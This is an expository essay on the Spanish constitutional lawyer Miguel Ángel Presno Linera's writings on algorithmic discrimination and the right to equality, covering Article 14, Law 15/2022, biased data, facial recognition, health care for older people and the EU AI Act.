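# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera on algorithmic discrimination and the right to equality

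## Presno Linera's writings on AI and the equality guarantees he starts from

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is professor of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo. Since 2022 he has written about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the fundamental rights in the Spanish Constitution, including the right to equality. Part of this work concerns algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment of a person or group that results from using an automated system, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a hospital choose between treatments. As a constitutional lawyer, he starts from existing equality guarantees and asks what they require of public authorities and companies.

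Presno Linera's view is spread across several texts. He laid the groundwork in an article for the Revista Jurídica de Asturias, *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022), which connects AI with the general theory of fundamental rights. That theory, which covers who holds a right, what it protects and whom it binds, comes from a book he published with five co-authors in 2004, before he took an interest in AI. Later in 2022 he published a short book of his own, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022), with a section of about five pages, out of 144, on the ban on discrimination. In a review with the same title, Pérez García (2023) recommends the book as a handbook rather than a treatise.

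Presno Linera sets out the equality guarantees most fully in a chapter on older people and health care in *La discriminación de las personas mayores en el ámbito de la salud* (2023), a report by HelpAge International España, a foundation that works for older people. *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (2023) analysed the draft of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He is also one of the seven constitutional lawyers who answer questions in *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales*, a survey by Aba, Balaguer and colleagues (2025).

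His recent work is mostly about European regulation. He wrote about it with Meuwese in 2024, and his chapter *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa* (2025) discusses the AI Act alongside the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. In the September–December 2025 issue of the *Revista Española de Derecho Constitucional*, published by the Centro de Estudios Políticos y Constitucionales, he asks whether the Act guarantees the market or defends rights. *Il Regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), an article in an Italian journal, notes that the negotiations came under pressure from technology companies. Only one of these newer pieces has discrimination in its title, *The prohibition of artificial intelligence systems that evaluate and classify people* (2025), a chapter on one of the Act's outright bans. On his blog, he followed the treatment of older people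 during the pandemic from March 2020.

### Article 14 and the clauses around it

Article 14 of the Spanish Constitution declares Spaniards equal before the law and forbids discrimination by birth, race, sex, religion, opinion or "any other personal or social condition or circumstance". The list does not name age, disability or sexual orientation, so their protection under the article depends on the closing words. In the chapter for HelpAge International España, Presno Linera says that those words cover age "without doubt", and the Constitutional Court agrees. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, he adds a lack of digital knowledge to race, gender, age and sexual orientation as something for which people may suffer discrimination as AI spreads. He offers no argument or case for that addition. The open wording could cover it, but a court would still have to accept it as a ground of discrimination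 and decide how closely to examine measures based on it.

Presno Linera rarely reads Article 14 alone. The Constitution has no clause about discrimination against older patients, so he derives a prohibition from four articles together. Article 14 bans discrimination in general. Article 15 guarantees physical and moral integrity, which worse medical treatment would endanger. Article 43 protects health, and Article 50 requires public authorities to look after older people's welfare through social services that attend to their health problems, among other things. Articles 43 and 50 provide weaker support because they are "guiding principles" of social and economic policy, which a person can invoke in court only through the laws that develop them.

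Article 9.2 obliges public authorities to promote the conditions in which the freedom and equality of individuals and groups are "real and effective", and to remove obstacles to them. Presno Linera's 2022 article quotes it in a passage on political participation, beside the similar clause of the Italian Constitution of 1947, but does not base an argument about discrimination on it. When he discusses equality there, he relies on Article 1.1, which makes Spain a "social and democratic" state under the rule of law. He argues that a social state has to seek as much real equality as it can, and must therefore stop biases (systematic skews in a system's data, design or output) from becoming established in digital administration. Article 9.2 would have supported that argument at least as well, because it expressly requires public authorities to act against inequality in fact.

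The idea of a duty to act leads to a distinction he uses throughout his work on AI, between the subjective and objective dimensions of a fundamental right. The subjective dimension consists of the powers the right gives to the individual who holds it. The objective dimension is the duty of public authorities to protect and promote the right through law and action. For example, if a wheelchair user finds her polling station at the top of a staircase, the subjective dimension of the right to vote allows her to complain and go to court. The objective dimension requires the authorities to choose a building without stairs before anybody complains.

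Presno Linera takes the distinction between the subjective and objective dimensions of fundamental rights from case law. The German Federal Constitutional Court held in the Lüth judgment of 15 January 1958 that fundamental rights are claims against the state and also objective norms, whose content influences every part of the legal order and guides legislators, officials and judges. The Spanish Constitutional Court held the same in one of its first judgments, STC 25/1981. He thinks AI leaves the subjective dimension essentially unchanged but transforms the objective one, so he wants public duties to grow.

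### From the treaties to Law 15/2022

Presno Linera draws on European texts because Spanish courts, under Article 10.2 of the Constitution, interpret fundamental rights in line with the human rights treaties that Spain has ratified. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids distinctions by sex, race, colour, language, religion, opinion, origin, membership of a national minority, property, birth "or any other status", but it protects people only in their enjoyment of the rights in the Convention itself. Protocol 12, in force since 1 April 2005, removes that limit by covering every right that the law grants. It also separately forbids any public authority to discriminate against anyone.

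The drafters of Protocol 12 chose not to add age and disability to the list of grounds. Presno Linera recounts in the chapter for HelpAge International España that they thought additions legally unnecessary because the list was not exhaustive. They also feared that a longer list would suggest that discrimination on any ground still missing from it was permitted. The same reasoning supports his own reliance on open clauses, which can cover grounds that nobody foresaw in 1978 or 2000 without being amended.

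Article 20 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union proclaims equality before the law. Article 21 bans "any discrimination" and names grounds that the older texts leave out, including genetic features, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *¿Ha sido España país para viejos durante la emergencia sanitaria de COVID-19?*, Presno Linera (2020) cites the Charter alongside the Mangold judgment of November 2005, in which the EU's Court of Justice declared that non-discrimination on grounds of age is a general principle of Community law. The Charter binds Spain only when Spain applies EU law, but this condition matters less for AI now that the AI Act is itself EU law.

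Law 15/2022, of 12 July 2022, is Spain's general statute on equal treatment and non-discrimination. It turns the broad equality clauses into rules for particular fields, including health care, and binds companies as well as public bodies. Presno Linera concentrates on Article 15, which prohibits excluding anyone from a treatment or medical protocol because of disability, homelessness, age, sex or illness, unless properly documented medical reasons justify it. The article also requires health administrations to promote measures for groups with specific needs, such as older people. How much these protections help an individual claimant depends largely on the statute's procedural rules.

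Older health laws already gave some protection against age discrimination. The General Health Law of 1986 does not mention age, but Presno Linera reads its closing reference to any other personal or social circumstance as including it. The General Public Health Law of 2011 names age expressly.

Spanish law, like EU law, bans both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, as when a landlord turns away a tenant because she is 75. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral-looking rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A bank that stops serving people at the counter and accepts requests only through a phone app applies the same rule to all its customers, but the rule is harder on older people. Presno Linera's 2020 article reproduces figures showing that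 in 2019 internet use among Spaniards aged 65 to 74 was 35.5 percentage points lower than among those aged 16 to 24, down from a gap of 78.6 points in 2007.

In the chapter for HelpAge International España, Presno Linera does not draw this distinction and relies on the general ban. This is a gap in a discussion of AI, because the rule that does the harm often mentions no protected ground. Lousada Arochena (2024), who cites Presno Linera's book, asks whether every discriminatory bias fits the existing legal concepts or whether the law needs a new concept of algorithmic discrimination. Presno Linera argues in the chapter that constitutional, international and statutory rules already clearly forbid algorithmic discrimination. This is convincing with regard to the ban, since an open list of grounds does not depend on the technology used. But it does not answer Lousada Arochena's question, because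 a judge who accepts that the ban applies must still decide which kind of discrimination a particular bias amounts to.

### How he tests a measure for discrimination

Presno Linera takes his test for when different treatment amounts to discrimination from the Constitutional Court, chiefly from STC 63/2011 of 16 May 2011, and adopts it without changes. The first step is to decide whether two situations can count as equal. If they can, and a measure attaches different consequences to them, someone must offer a justification for the difference, and it must be objective and reasonable by generally accepted criteria. Without such a justification, the difference is arbitrary and Article 14 forbids it.

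In the same judgment, the Court included age among the conditions covered by the open formula of Article 14, and concluded that a legislature that distinguishes between people by age faces the strictest standard of constitutional review. Presno Linera quotes this passage in both the 2020 article and the 2023 chapter. In his summaries of the case law, he does not explain what the stricter standard requires beyond the ordinary one.

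Strict review still allows some uses of age. Presno Linera also cites STC 69/1991, where the Court held that lawmakers may take personal circumstances into account when these are relevant to a legitimate aim that is not itself discriminatory. A retirement pension that begins at a set age is one example. By contrast, in STC 3/2018 of 22 January 2018, the Court found discrimination on grounds of both age and disability. The regional government of Madrid had refused a person with an intellectual disability a place in a residential centre for people with disabilities because of his or her age.

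### The 2020 care-home order

Presno Linera applies the test to a measure unrelated to AI. On 30 April 2020, about six weeks into Spain's COVID-19 state of alarm, the government issued Order SND/380/2020, which let people aged 14 and over go out again to exercise. It excluded people with symptoms, those in isolation after a diagnosis and those in quarantine after contact with a possible case. Until 25 May, it also excluded everyone who lived in a care home for older people. Spain had 372,985 care-home places in 2019, according to Presno Linera's 2020 article, and at 75 to 80 percent occupancy they housed between 280,000 and 300,000 people.

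In the chapter for HelpAge International España, he first objects that the order contradicted itself. Its preamble described physical activity as especially beneficial for older adults because it keeps them mobile, reduces falls and helps preserve their cognitive functions. A few lines later, the order excluded care-home residents from that activity to protect "one of the most vulnerable groups", and gave no further reasons. Presno Linera finds that phrase paternalistic. Many residents could decide for themselves, and their rights to freedom of movement and the protection of health were at stake.

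His main complaint is that the ban did not distinguish between residents by the risk they posed. It applied equally to people with a diagnosis and to healthy residents with no symptoms or risky contacts, whether or not a walk would have endangered anyone else in the home. The order gave no "objective and reasonable" criterion for the exclusion. He finds it disproportionate at the very least under the General Public Health Law of 2011, which forbids age discrimination in public health measures.

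The government could have defended its ban on care-home residents' walks better than it did in writing. Residents share dining rooms, corridors and carers, so one infection caught outside could kill many people, while a pensioner who lives alone poses no such danger. That difference is relevant, and in April 2020 nobody could measure the risk well. Presno Linera replies that milder measures were available. Residents could have walked close to the building, at a fixed hour, with a relative, carer or volunteer. He also points out that staff, who were short of protective equipment, were among the main routes by which the virus entered the homes, and the ban did nothing about that. His argument therefore holds even if one accepts the danger, because he objects to a blanket rule that nobody had justified, not to precaution as such.

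Presno Linera's argument needs more care about whom the order treated differently. The order separated people in care homes from everyone else, not old from young, since an 80-year-old in her own flat could go out to exercise. The age judgments therefore do not settle the case on their own. The claim has to rest either on the open clause of Article 14, with residence in a care home as the "personal or social condition", or on the fact that residents of homes for older people are old almost by definition. Presno Linera does not choose between these two grounds. He also cites no judgment on the order, and calls the discrimination "apparent".

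Presno Linera also criticises the lack of evidence. More than three years after the state of alarm began, the authorities had published no official count of deaths in care homes from COVID-19 or similar symptoms, which makes it hard to judge how each home was run. He cites Flores Giménez's *Derechos de las personas mayores y discriminación en las residencias geriátricas*, which refers to numerous studies and reports of acts and omissions that may have contributed to serious violations of residents' rights. In 2020 he had already written that Spain generally lacked the data to tell whether older people suffer discrimination in practice, even though the law clearly forbids it.

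## How AI systems come to discriminate, in the cases he discusses

A shortage of data about older people can also lead software to treat them worse, because most current AI systems learn from data. In his chapter for HelpAge International España, Presno Linera explains that from the 1950s to the 1990s, AI mostly meant programs that applied rules taken from human experts. Since about 2000, the dominant method has been machine learning, in which a program looks for patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions or decisions. Someone who suspected a rule-based program of discrimination could search it for the rule responsible, but a machine-learning system may contain no such rule, and its bias may come from records that nobody considered unfair.

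### Where the bias comes from

According to Pérez García's review, Presno Linera warns in his book that algorithms given biased information produce equally biased results in new cases, so situations people want to change keep recurring. Suppose a benefits office has for years investigated immigrants more often than other claimants. Its files will show more detected fraud among immigrants even if everyone cheats at the same rate, and a program that learns from those files will send investigators back to immigrants. The investigators then add their findings to the files, and the next version of the program learns from them.

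Data can also mislead by leaving people out. Presno Linera's chapter summarises a 2021 report in which the World Health Organization warned that health systems built mainly on data from rich countries may work badly for patients in poorer ones. A low average error rate can hide this kind of failure. If a program errs on 2 percent of 900 people from a majority and 20 percent of 100 people from a minority, it makes 38 mistakes in 1,000 cases. That is an error rate of only 3.8 percent, but 20 of the 38 mistakes affect the minority, who make up a tenth of the people.

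Deleting the protected ground from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other variables can stand in for it. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, the constitutional lawyer Mario Hernández Ramos gives the example of shoe size, which is harmless in itself, but large sizes point to men and small ones to women. He adds that postcodes can cause a similar problem in predictive policing when the data cover areas with more recorded crime.

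When he writes about data protection in his 2022 article, Presno Linera describes a mechanism closely related to stand-in variables, though he does not discuss such variables in connection with equality. A person who agrees to share two or three apparently trivial facts cannot foresee the "baby data" produced when someone combines them with a much larger set. His concern there is consent, but a company can use the same kind of inference to learn about someone's religion or health without asking, which also matters for equality.

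Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) divide the subject more finely, into five forms of algorithmic discrimination: biased correlations, proxies, algorithmic groups, algorithmic mismatch and negative feedback loops. Algorithmic groups may be the hardest for lawyers to deal with. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, another of the lawyers in the survey, points out that algorithms can generate new groups that match none of the traditional ones but still leave their members vulnerable. For example, an insurer's program might charge more to everyone who fills in forms at night. Presno Linera's open-ended reading of Article 14 could in theory cover such a group, but its members would first have to find out that they belonged to it.

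The obvious remedy is better data, though he and his sources differ a little on what that requires. In the 2022 article he quotes a European Parliament resolution of 3 May 2022, according to which training on as much personal data as EU law allows is one of the most efficient ways to reduce bias. A year later, in the chapter on older people, he writes that a lot of data is not enough and that it must also be of high quality. The later view is better, because more files from the benefits office in the example would only give the program more evidence of the old suspicion. More data does help when a group is missing, but its members then give up some privacy in exchange for fairer treatment, which is presumably why he asks for safeguards when older people contribute their data.

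### A biased system and a biased official

Presno Linera uses the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence of 19 February 2020 to explain why discrimination by AI deserves special concern. The Commission accepted that prejudice is a risk in every social or economic activity and that human decisions can be wrong. But it warned that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, without the social controls that govern human behaviour. Presno Linera repeats the passage almost unchanged in the 2022 article, and it appears again on the first page of the book's section on discrimination.

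The point about numbers is easy to accept, because an official who distrusts foreign applicants can harm only the people whose files she handles, and a colleague may decide differently. If the whole ministry uses one biased program, every applicant faces the same bias.

The point about social controls needs more argument than he gives it. An official may hold back because colleagues, superiors or journalists might notice, or because she would be ashamed. These pressures don't affect software, but they can still affect the people who buy the program and sign its decisions, provided they can see what it does. Pérez García makes a similar point in his review of Presno Linera's book. He argues that an openly racist police officer is a smaller problem than one who knows how to hide his racism, so he worries more about AI's opacity than its bias.

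Uniform decisions are also easier to test and correct. An auditor can run the same application through a program twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. The same test would not work on an official, who would remember the file. A correction to the program also reaches every office at once. Presno Linera quotes the Parliament's view that people can sometimes correct AI bias, and that they can and should use AI to reduce discrimination, but he does not weigh it against the argument about scale. The two passages together suggest that using a single system increases both the harm a biased program can do and the good a corrected one can do.

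According to a review by Andrea Gulías Piñeiro (2024), Presno Linera also observes in the book that algorithms lack the empathy a person may bring to legal concepts such as good faith or good conduct, and that this can produce unequal treatment. That is plausible for a claimant with an unusual story. But an official who is free to show empathy could show it only to people like herself, so the point is a better argument for keeping people involved than for trusting them.

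### Faces

Presno Linera's clearest example of uneven error comes from the same White Paper. Some programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph rarely make mistakes with lighter-skinned men but often do with darker-skinned women. He gives no figures. The finding goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. These figures describe products that were already about two years old when the Commission published its White Paper, so they don't measure how today's systems perform.

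The example is still useful for the law, because the programs applied the same procedure to every face. Darker-skinned women got the worst results, so an average for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have hidden part of the gap. A claimant who compared herself only with men, or only with white people, would understate her case.

On identifying whose face is in a picture, Presno Linera cites the European Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal law. It stated that many identification technologies then in use disproportionately misidentify or misclassify racialised people, certain ethnic communities, LGBTI people, children, older people and women. A false match is more harmful than a wrong guess about gender because it can lead the police to the wrong person. Presno Linera presents this finding alongside the one on gender classification, but error rates for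 one task are weak evidence of error rates for the other.

The Parliament also wrote in the resolution that people have a right to be identified correctly and a right not to be identified at all unless the law requires it for compelling and legitimate reasons of public interest. A camera network that recognised everyone equally well would resolve the complaint about discrimination but could still violate the right not to be identified. Presno Linera supports a general ban on live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, on grounds of privacy and data protection.

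### Predicting who will reoffend

Presno Linera again relies on the White Paper when he discusses programs that predict reoffending. In it, the Commission warned that some of these algorithms may show racial or gender bias and give different probabilities of reoffending for men and women, or for nationals and foreigners. He connects the example with personal liberty and the ban on arbitrary detention. Someone with an unfairly high score could spend longer in prison, so the unequal treatment would also harm their right to liberty.

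He does not answer the hard question of when a difference between groups is wrong. If men reoffend more often than women, an accurate program will give men higher scores on average. Under the Constitutional Court's test, the state would have to justify the difference by objective and reasonable criteria, and it could cite the program's accuracy. A man who poses little risk could reply that he is being kept in prison because of what other men have done.

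A difference in error rates between groups would be stronger evidence of discrimination than a difference in averages. If, among people who never commit another crime, the program labelled foreigners dangerous twice as often as nationals, the state could not defend that gap by saying that foreigners reoffend more, because nobody in the comparison reoffended. Even then, a foreigner would have a harder legal case to make than a woman or a member of a racial minority, because Article 14 refers to Spaniards and names sex and race but not nationality.

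### Prices, benefits and work

With personalised pricing, a seller uses what it knows about a customer to decide what to charge. In the 2022 article, Presno Linera writes that this can be a covert way of applying discriminatory rates, and he wants consumers to have means of fighting it. He cites a paper by Marc Bourreau and Alexandre de Streel on regulating personalised prices. He discusses the subject more briefly in the 2025 survey, where he says that AI exposes consumers to abusive prices "in certain circumstances" but doesn't specify them.

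Because the pricing is "covert", a customer who pays 75 euros for a hotel room does not normally learn that somebody else paid 60, so she has no reason to complain. But a difference in price is not in itself discrimination in the legal sense. A hotel can charge more to people who book late without involving any protected ground. If its program has learned that older customers compare fewer offers, and charges them more for that reason, the price depends on age, which is a protected ground. Presno Linera's remark leaves out this link, which a claimant would have to prove.

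The last section of the book's chapter on particular rights covers social benefits. According to Gulías Piñeiro's review, the concern is that public bodies can use AI to grant, refuse or withdraw aid and services, so that an algorithm replaces a responsible official. Presno Linera sees risks to social protection, human dignity, access to the courts and non-discrimination. In the survey, he expects algorithms to take over more of the management of unemployment benefit and social assistance.

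The scale argument is probably strongest in this case, because a claimant can get state benefits only from the state, whereas a shopper who dislikes one website can try another. The case also illustrates his suggestion in the survey that people may suffer discrimination for lacking digital knowledge. A claimant who cannot use the online form may lose money she is entitled to, whatever the algorithm would have decided about her.

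On work, his answer to the first question in the survey by Aba and colleagues describes how employers can use AI for surveillance, by processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and their private conversations, or by predicting whether they will demonstrate, join a union or strike. He notes that Article 5.1.f of the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and that a 2024 EU directive protects people who work through digital platforms. He also cites the labour lawyer Adrián Todolí, who wants protection against algorithmic excesses to cover every company that uses automated monitoring or decisions. Presno Linera does not spell out the discrimination problem here, which is that an employer who can predict a strike can also stop promoting the likely strikers. Neither this answer nor the 2022 article examines hiring software or credit scoring as a case of discrimination.

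### Older patients

Presno Linera's most developed case concerns health care. In the chapter for HelpAge International España, he argues that systems used to help doctors diagnose illness or choose a treatment need data from older people, because otherwise they may recommend treatment that is unsuitable or harmful for these patients. If a program that suggests drug doses has learned almost entirely from patients under 60, for example, it may recommend too much for an 80-year-old woman whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly. This could happen without anyone deciding to treat her worse, and even if the program doesn't record her age.

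He presents this as a risk and names no system that has harmed older patients in this way. The mechanism is credible without an example, but the size of the problem in Spanish hospitals is unknown.

Article 15 of Law 15/2022 forbids excluding anyone from treatment because of age without proper medical reasons. It would apply directly if a hospital used a program that removed everybody over 80 from the list for intensive care. The hospital would then have to show medical reasons, and a low score from the program would hardly count as one by itself. The article applies less clearly to the woman who received too high a dose, because the hospital did treat her. She would have to argue that worse treatment amounts to exclusion, or rely on the general ban on discrimination. The same article also requires health administrations to promote measures for groups with specific needs, and this duty is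 a better basis for demanding good data before anyone is hurt.

The chapter also touches on unequal access to the technology itself. Care robots could help older people move around, wash or remember their medicine, but some are so expensive that many who need one could not afford it. The danger is that only richer patients would benefit, even when the robots work well.

### The enhanced candidate

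Presno Linera also considers a case in which technology would give its user an advantage over everyone else. Article 23.2 of the Constitution guarantees citizens equal access to public office and public posts, and the Constitutional Court held in STC 47/1990 that the requirements for access may not be discriminatory. In the 2022 article, he imagines a candidate who has artificially improved her memory, concentration or eyesight. He argues that this enhancement would make the competition unequal, so the right of access might not protect its use. He makes an exception for a future in which everybody could have the same enhancements and the conditions of access allowed for them.

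Presno Linera holds that enhanced people keep their fundamental rights. Earlier in the article he discusses Neil Harbisson, an artist with an electronic eye attached to his head. In 2004 the British government refused to renew Harbisson's passport because of the device, but it eventually accepted a photograph that showed it. The difficulty is where to draw the line in an examination. A deaf candidate who hears through an implant is only catching up with the others, and a rule against her device would discriminate on grounds of disability. His objection does not cover her, because he objects only to technology that makes a candidate superior. His wording leaves open what should happen if a later implant lets her hear better than anyone else in the room.

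Pérez García raises a different objection to the case in his review of Presno Linera's book. He argues that study and training are artificial too, and that if a candidate may complain about a rival's implant, a lazy candidate may complain about a rival's hard work. One reply, suggested by the exception for enhancements open to everybody, is that the implant is unfair because other candidates cannot get it, whereas anyone can study. This reply is only partly convincing, because preparing for Spain's public-service examinations can take years, and a candidate whose parents support her has more time to study than one who works nights.

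## Why he asks for stronger public duties and not new rights

Presno Linera does not think any of these cases calls for a new fundamental right. In the chapter for HelpAge International España, he writes that older patients need no new rights against AI, because existing rules protect their health, require their consent to treatment and forbid algorithmic discrimination. Asked in the 2025 survey by Aba and colleagues (question 4) whether Spain should add a fundamental right to its Constitution to deal with the risks of AI, he answered no, at least for the moment, because the clauses that recognise existing rights are abstract and open enough to cover those risks.

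His argument rests on a distinction between the subjective and objective dimensions of a right. The subjective dimension is what a person can demand. A patient could always demand that a hospital not treat her worse because of her age, and she can demand the same of a hospital that uses software. The objective dimension is the duty of public authorities to make each right as effective as the law allows. AI has made that duty harder to fulfil, so legislators and administrations have to do more.

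He mostly asserts this contrast between the two dimensions without arguing for it, but the cases above give a reason for it. The woman who receives too high a dose cannot know that the program learned from younger patients, so she still has the power to complain but can hardly use it. To protect her, somebody has to check the data before the hospital installs the program.

Presno Linera relies on STC 76/2019 of 22 May 2019 to argue that the legislature has a duty to act. Spain's electoral law had allowed political parties to collect data on people's political opinions if they offered "adequate guarantees", without specifying any. The Constitutional Court struck the provision down and held that the legislature must adapt the protection of personal data, with stricter requirements where necessary. The judgment supports him only up to a point, because the legislature lost for authorising a dangerous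 practice without safeguards, not for failing to legislate at all. By analogy, a statute that let a ministry score benefit claimants by algorithm, with no control of bias, would be vulnerable. The judgment is much weaker support for a complaint that there is no statute on algorithms.

His test case for new rights is the campaign for "neurorights", led by the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and his group at Columbia University. They want the law to recognise five rights, including mental privacy and protection against algorithmic bias. In October 2021 Chile amended its Constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Presno Linera concludes that the Spanish Constitution already covers all five rights. For instance, he places mental privacy under Article 18 and treats protection against bias as an application of Article 14. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Cotino Hueso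 also considers neurorights unnecessary. But he accepts that a new right can have symbolic and educational force and may prompt closer scrutiny by the courts, benefits that Presno Linera does not consider.

Presno Linera rejects only new fundamental rights. He wants consumers to have access to human review, and he welcomes a patient's right to ask for an explanation, which patients would surely see as a new right. In the same survey, Hernández Ramos describes such powers better, calling them instrumental because they help people use the substantive rights they already have. He notes that neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI creates a new substantive right, but that the convention requires states to provide remedies and enough information to use them. He also observes that demand for new rights grows where there is little regulation of AI. If he is right,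 Presno Linera's opposition to new fundamental rights is sensible as long as Europe keeps regulating AI.

### Binding law and the precautionary principle

In his 2022 article, Presno Linera argues that the rule of law requires legal rules, not just ethical ones, to govern the development and use of AI, and that courts must be able to review how an administration uses it. His example is the Spanish tax agency. In its plan for 2020–2023, the agency promised to finish automating its procedures with AI and to treat taxpayers uniformly. If that uniform treatment were biased, taxpayers could not rely on an ethics code to challenge it in court.

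He adds that Spain needs organic laws, which require an absolute majority in the lower house, when AI affects the core of a fundamental right. Equality on its own does not require an organic law, because the Constitutional Court limits that requirement to the rights in Articles 15 to 29. Law 15/2022 is an ordinary statute.

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a danger before science can measure it. Presno Linera quotes the European Commission's communication of 2 February 2000, under which the principle applies only when potentially dangerous effects have been identified and scientific assessment cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. He finds the principle in Article 18 of the Constitution, which requires the law to limit the use of computers so as to protect privacy and the full exercise of rights. He wants the principle at the centre of any regulation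 of AI.

Algorithmic bias fits the Commission's conditions well, since people know it exists but rarely know how much of it a given hospital has. The principle is less useful for choosing between a program and the official it would replace, because if the official already discriminates, delaying a fairer program also does harm.

The Spanish government completed its Charter of Digital Rights on 14 July 2021, but Presno Linera writes that it has no legal force, which its drafters admitted in the preamble. In his view, Spain still lacked binding rules on transparent algorithms, effective ways to fight discrimination and bias, and appeals against decisions by AI systems, among many other things. Portugal, by contrast, had put its own charter into a statute, Law 27/2021 of 17 May. Article 9 of that law requires processes to prevent prejudice and discrimination in the use of AI. It also gives people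 the right to learn of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect them and to appeal against them, and it makes those decisions open to audit.

The Portuguese law is weaker than this contrast suggests, because it grants appeals and audits only "as provided by law", so a claimant has to look for another statute. Spain has also tried binding digital rights, in Organic Law 3/2018. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Cotino Hueso complains that these rights had no tangible effect because nobody developed them in enough detail. He also notes that the Spanish Charter goes further than EU data protection law by extending human review beyond fully automated decisions. Presno Linera is right that a charter without legal force is not enough, but a vague statute may leave a claimant almost as badly off.

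Article 23 of Law 15/2022 has that weakness. It requires public administrations to "favour" mechanisms that make their decision-making algorithms take account of bias minimisation, transparency and accountability, "whenever technically feasible". The mechanisms must cover design and training data and address any potential discriminatory impact. Administrations must also promote impact assessments and prioritise transparency, and both they and companies must promote ethical and trustworthy AI. Nearly all of these duties require an effort rather than a result, so an administration with a biased program could plausibly claim to have complied. The law's general ban on discrimination has no such qualifiers. In the chapter for HelpAge International España, Presno Linera quotes Article 15 of this law but not Article 23, and he writes that Spain has no rules on AI yet, which was a slight exaggeration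 in September 2023.

### What companies owe

A duty that bound only the state would not cover most employers, shops and insurers. Presno Linera extends it to private parties on two grounds. Article 9.1 subjects citizens as well as public authorities to the Constitution, and a social and democratic state has to make rights effective between private parties, at least in some cases. But in his view, how far a right binds a private party, and whether it requires action or only restraint, depends on the particular legal relationship.

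His main examples concern workers and consumers. Employers should tell workers before they introduce AI and be open about how it affects working conditions. Consumers should know when they are dealing with an AI system. He takes further duties from a European Parliament resolution of 20 October 2020, which called on developers of high-risk technologies to anticipate foreseeable misuse and on companies to take responsibility for harm they fail to prevent. The Parliament also wanted authorities that outsource AI to include their own ethical standards in the contract. This is especially important for public services, because a ministry may buy its software from a company that has no contact with claimants.

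A resolution of this kind is not binding, so here he relies on the type of text he finds inadequate elsewhere. Some binding law already existed. Since 2021, Spain's Workers' Statute has required companies to inform works councils of the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

### Old concepts and new groups

Lousada Arochena (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos discriminatorios*, sorts biases by source to test whether existing law is enough. When the bias lies in a program's design, the old concepts mostly work. The Deliveroo algorithm that a court in Bologna found discriminatory in 2020 is an ordinary case of indirect discrimination. When giving out shifts, it penalised couriers who had failed to log on, and made no exception for those who had been on strike, ill or caring for a relative.

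Bias that comes from the data is harder to classify. Lousada Arochena argues that using an AI system is a way of carrying out a task, like hiring through a consultancy, and not the neutral-looking criterion that indirect discrimination requires. The criterion is inside the program, and an employer who only rents the program may be unable to inspect it. The criterion may also be a correlation that explains nothing, such as the one the start-up Gild found between visiting Japanese manga sites and being good at writing code.

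The law on intersectional discrimination targets specific prejudice against people who belong to several protected groups at once, such as older disabled women from a religious minority. But a program can exclude them without any prejudice, and there may be too few of them for the exclusion to show up in statistics.

The open list in Article 14 determines which characteristics the law protects, so it does not help with Lousada Arochena's difficulty, which is to say what the employer did that counts as discrimination. A better reply, which Presno Linera does not make, starts from the Constitutional Court's requirement of an objective and reasonable justification. If a ministry cannot explain why its program rejected one of two comparable claimants, it cannot provide that justification, and the claimant does not have to find the hidden criterion first.

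For bias in the data, Lousada Arochena proposes that an adverse impact combined with a breach of the AI Act's transparency requirements should count as discrimination that the defendant may not justify. He leaves open whether the courts should develop this rule or the legislature should rewrite the definitions, but neither option requires a new fundamental right. His objection therefore weakens Presno Linera's statement that the rules are already clear more than it weakens Presno Linera's case against new rights.

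Cotino Hueso's point that algorithms create groups outside the traditional categories is harder to answer. The Constitutional Court reads Article 14 more narrowly than its open wording, which seems to cover such groups. In STC 62/2008 it held that not every criterion for treating people differently is a prohibited ground, since otherwise the ban on discrimination would merge with the general principle of equality. Filling in forms at night, the habit for which an insurer's program might charge more, has no history of exclusion behind it, unlike disability or sexual orientation.

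The night-time applicants could still use the general principle of equality against a public authority. That principle requires a reason for any difference in treatment, though courts apply it more leniently than the rules on sex or race. The applicants would have very little to rely on against the insurer, because a company may normally distinguish between customers on grounds that the law does not protect. These replies are not Presno Linera's either; his survey answers on equality, the theory of rights and new rights do not address the point.

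In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Cotino Hueso concludes that lawyers must look beyond the individual claimant. He compares the social harm done by AI to environmental damage, which individual claims capture badly, and argues that the objective dimension of rights justifies legislation against such harm. This argument supports Presno Linera's preference for public duties, but it is harder to reconcile with his answer to the third question, in which he expects AI to bring no substantial constitutional change in what fundamental rights protect or how people assert them.

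### What he would ban

In 2022 Presno Linera wanted to prohibit some uses of AI. He suggested a general ban on live facial recognition, with exceptions, and a ban on authorities using systems that work from known or predicted personal characteristics when the decision rests on automated processing alone. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it removed the exceptions for live facial recognition from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and added five other bans. In his article on the proposal, Presno Linera rightly doubted that the total ban on live recognition would last and rightly expected governments to resist the ban on predictive policing.

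| Use of AI | European Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Total ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions for certain victims, missing people, serious threats and suspects in listed crimes |
| Identifying people in recorded video | Ban, except with a judge's prior authorisation in serious cases | No ban, but high-risk rules and authorisation by a judge or an administrative authority |
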